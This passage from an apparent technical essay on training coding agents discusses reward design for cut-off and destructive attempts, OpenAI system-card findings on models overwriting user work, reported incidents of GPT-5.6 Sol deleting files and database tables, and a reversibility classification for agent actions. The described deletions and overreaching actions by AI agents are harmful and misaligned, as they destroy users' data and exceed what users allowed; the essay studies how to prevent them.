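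Their analysis assumes a critic, and the critic's estimates keep falling during the useless steps. The advantage of an early action includes these later falls, so a good question can get a negative advantage because of what happened long afterwards. Their formal condition for this is hard to meet, because the estimates would have to fall by more in total than the number of steps between the question and the trap. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, accurate estimates can't fall by more than 1. But they measured a downward drift in the advantages of early tokens in failed attempts, and stopping the attempts sooner reduced it.

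Their method ends an attempt when simple signs, such as repeated questions, show that progress has stalled. Across five tasks, it improved results by up to 30 points and cut the tokens generated in training by up to 34%.

In a broken sandbox, the same rule would remove the 130 useless steps and keep the deletion that caused them. But Zou and colleagues designed the rule to avoid penalizing the actions before the trap. If one of those actions created the trap, the shortened attempt needs a low score. Otherwise, the agent will learn no more about the deletion than it would with filtering.

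### Putting a price on damage

The grader could also give −1 to any attempt that deleted the user's data, even if the tests pass. The rewards in the example would then be three 1s, two −1s and three 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.781. Careful successes would get +1.12 and destructive ones −1.44. The table compares this with the other treatments. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, compromises by counting cut-off attempts in the group's mean and standard deviation but leaving them out of the loss. The table's second row assumes that these attempts score 0.

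| Treatment | Careful successes | Destructive successes | Cut-off attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs score 0 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Cut-offs score 0, left out of the loss only | +0.77 | +0.77 | No update |
| Cut-offs left out of the statistics and the loss | 0 | 0 | No update |
| Damage scores −1, cut-offs 0 | +1.12 | −1.44 | −0.16 |
| Damage scores −1, cut-offs left out of both | +0.82 | −1.22 | No update |

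In the third row, the five remaining attempts all score 1, so none of them is better than average and the agent learns nothing from the task. Only the check for damage separates careful successes from destructive ones, regardless of how the cut-offs are treated.

The penalty must also take off more than half the reward before training discourages the deletion. If a destructive success still earned 0.5, the group's mean would also be 0.5 and the destructive attempts would have an advantage of 0. On a harder task, where the only two successes were destructive and the other six attempts scored 0, any positive score for the destructive attempts would reinforce them. The grader would have to score them below an ordinary failure to discourage the damage.

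Even a huge penalty has no effect if all eight attempts in a group cause the same damage. Whether they all score −1 or all score −1,000, each score equals the group's mean, so every attempt gets an advantage of 0. A critic trained on other tasks might have predicted a higher score, which would make the advantages negative, but a method that only compares attempts within a group has no such prediction to use. With that method, the agent has to avoid the damage at least once before it can learn to avoid it more often.

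Scoring damage at the end also doesn't show which action caused it, so the model has to learn this from many attempts. Every token in a destructive attempt gets an advantage of −1.44, including the tokens that fixed the bug. But the bug fix also appears in careful successes, which get positive advantages, while the deletion doesn't.

### Training models not to destroy data

OpenAI has used rewards to discourage a coding model from reverting a user's edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its earlier coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes the user had made while they were working. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The sandbox then contained something worth preserving, and preserving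 it counted toward the reward. OpenAI also changed the model's instructions in its command-line tool so that it would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published later in 2026, reports that OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without such prompts. The evaluation places a user's changes and data where the model is likely to overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites but matched it on a combined measure that also requires completing the task. The combined measure matters because a model could avoid every overwrite by doing nothing.

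The same system card reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, although the rates were low. Soon after the release, users reported losing data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one case in which the model ran destructive tests that cleared database tables, and another in which the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on a Mac after giving the agent full access to it.

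According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent was running without a sandbox in most of the cases. It tried to redefine HOME, the setting that tells programs where a user's files are, to point to a temporary directory, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. If an agent did this in a disposable container and was graded only on its patch, the mistake could go unpunished. The training described in the system cards concerned overwriting a user's work, and an agent that has learned to leave conflicting edits alone may still be careless when it cleans up temporary files.

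In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic computer environments, including actions that cause data loss. The comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any reward for preserving data.

### What a snapshot cannot restore

A grader that is meant to penalize permanent damage needs a rule for what counts as permanent. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. The class depends on the action's arguments as well as the tool, and on who would have to undo it:

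- R0 is the class for actions that only read.
- R1 actions can be undone exactly.
- R2 actions can be undone except for a limited difference that the person responsible accepts.
- R3 is the default for destructive changes within a closed system.
- R4 covers disclosure to outsiders, and any action the classifier doesn't recognize.

A change can be undone exactly only if someone recorded the whole earlier state, the agent or person responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Training in a closed container meets all three conditions, because the container's image holds the earlier state and nobody else uses the container. A deletion command that is harmless in training can therefore cause permanent loss on a user's computer. An agent that learns only from its score in the container has no reason to distinguish the two cases.

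Even in a training sandbox, an agent's actions can have effects outside it. Song and colleagues keep network access open so that the agent can install software. Resetting the container would not recall a message the agent had sent or a file it had published. Waghmare and Sufi classify delivery to outsiders as R4 even if the agent can delete the stored message, because people may already have read it.

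Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the saved copy. This returned the file to its original contents but erased the second writer's changes. A method that merged the two versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. The same problem occurred in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created made the database look as it had before but also erased a row someone else had added. A grader that compares the final state with the original would give both restorations full marks.

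Undo commands can also leave traces or miss part of the state. In SQLite, a common database program, removing a newly created table left behind an empty internal table that wasn't there before. In Git, which records versions of code, undoing a commit made during a merge didn't restore the record that a merge was in progress. Waghmare and Sufi had provisionally classed this action as R1, but the test showed that the label doesn't always hold.

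They classified 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Of these, 333 only read data, and 115 were in R4, more than half of the tools that change anything. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the draft in only 75 of 148 cases and were higher in 67. Much of the disagreement concerned who could carry out a repair and whether an outsider might have seen the change.

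Waghmare and Sufi use the classes to decide, while an agent is working, when it should ask a person for approval. They applied this rule to 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 runs, an attacker had successfully manipulated the agent and they could identify the harmful action. Their rule would have required approval before every one of these actions, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have caught 18. Their rule would have caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak of data the agent has already read. In 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler one.

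A designer could use the same classes to set penalties in training, though Waghmare and Sufi did not test this. The grader would have to assign each command the class it would have on a user's computer, because nearly every command is R1 in the container. It would also have to read both the patch and the record of commands, and read those of cut-off attempts before any filter removes them.
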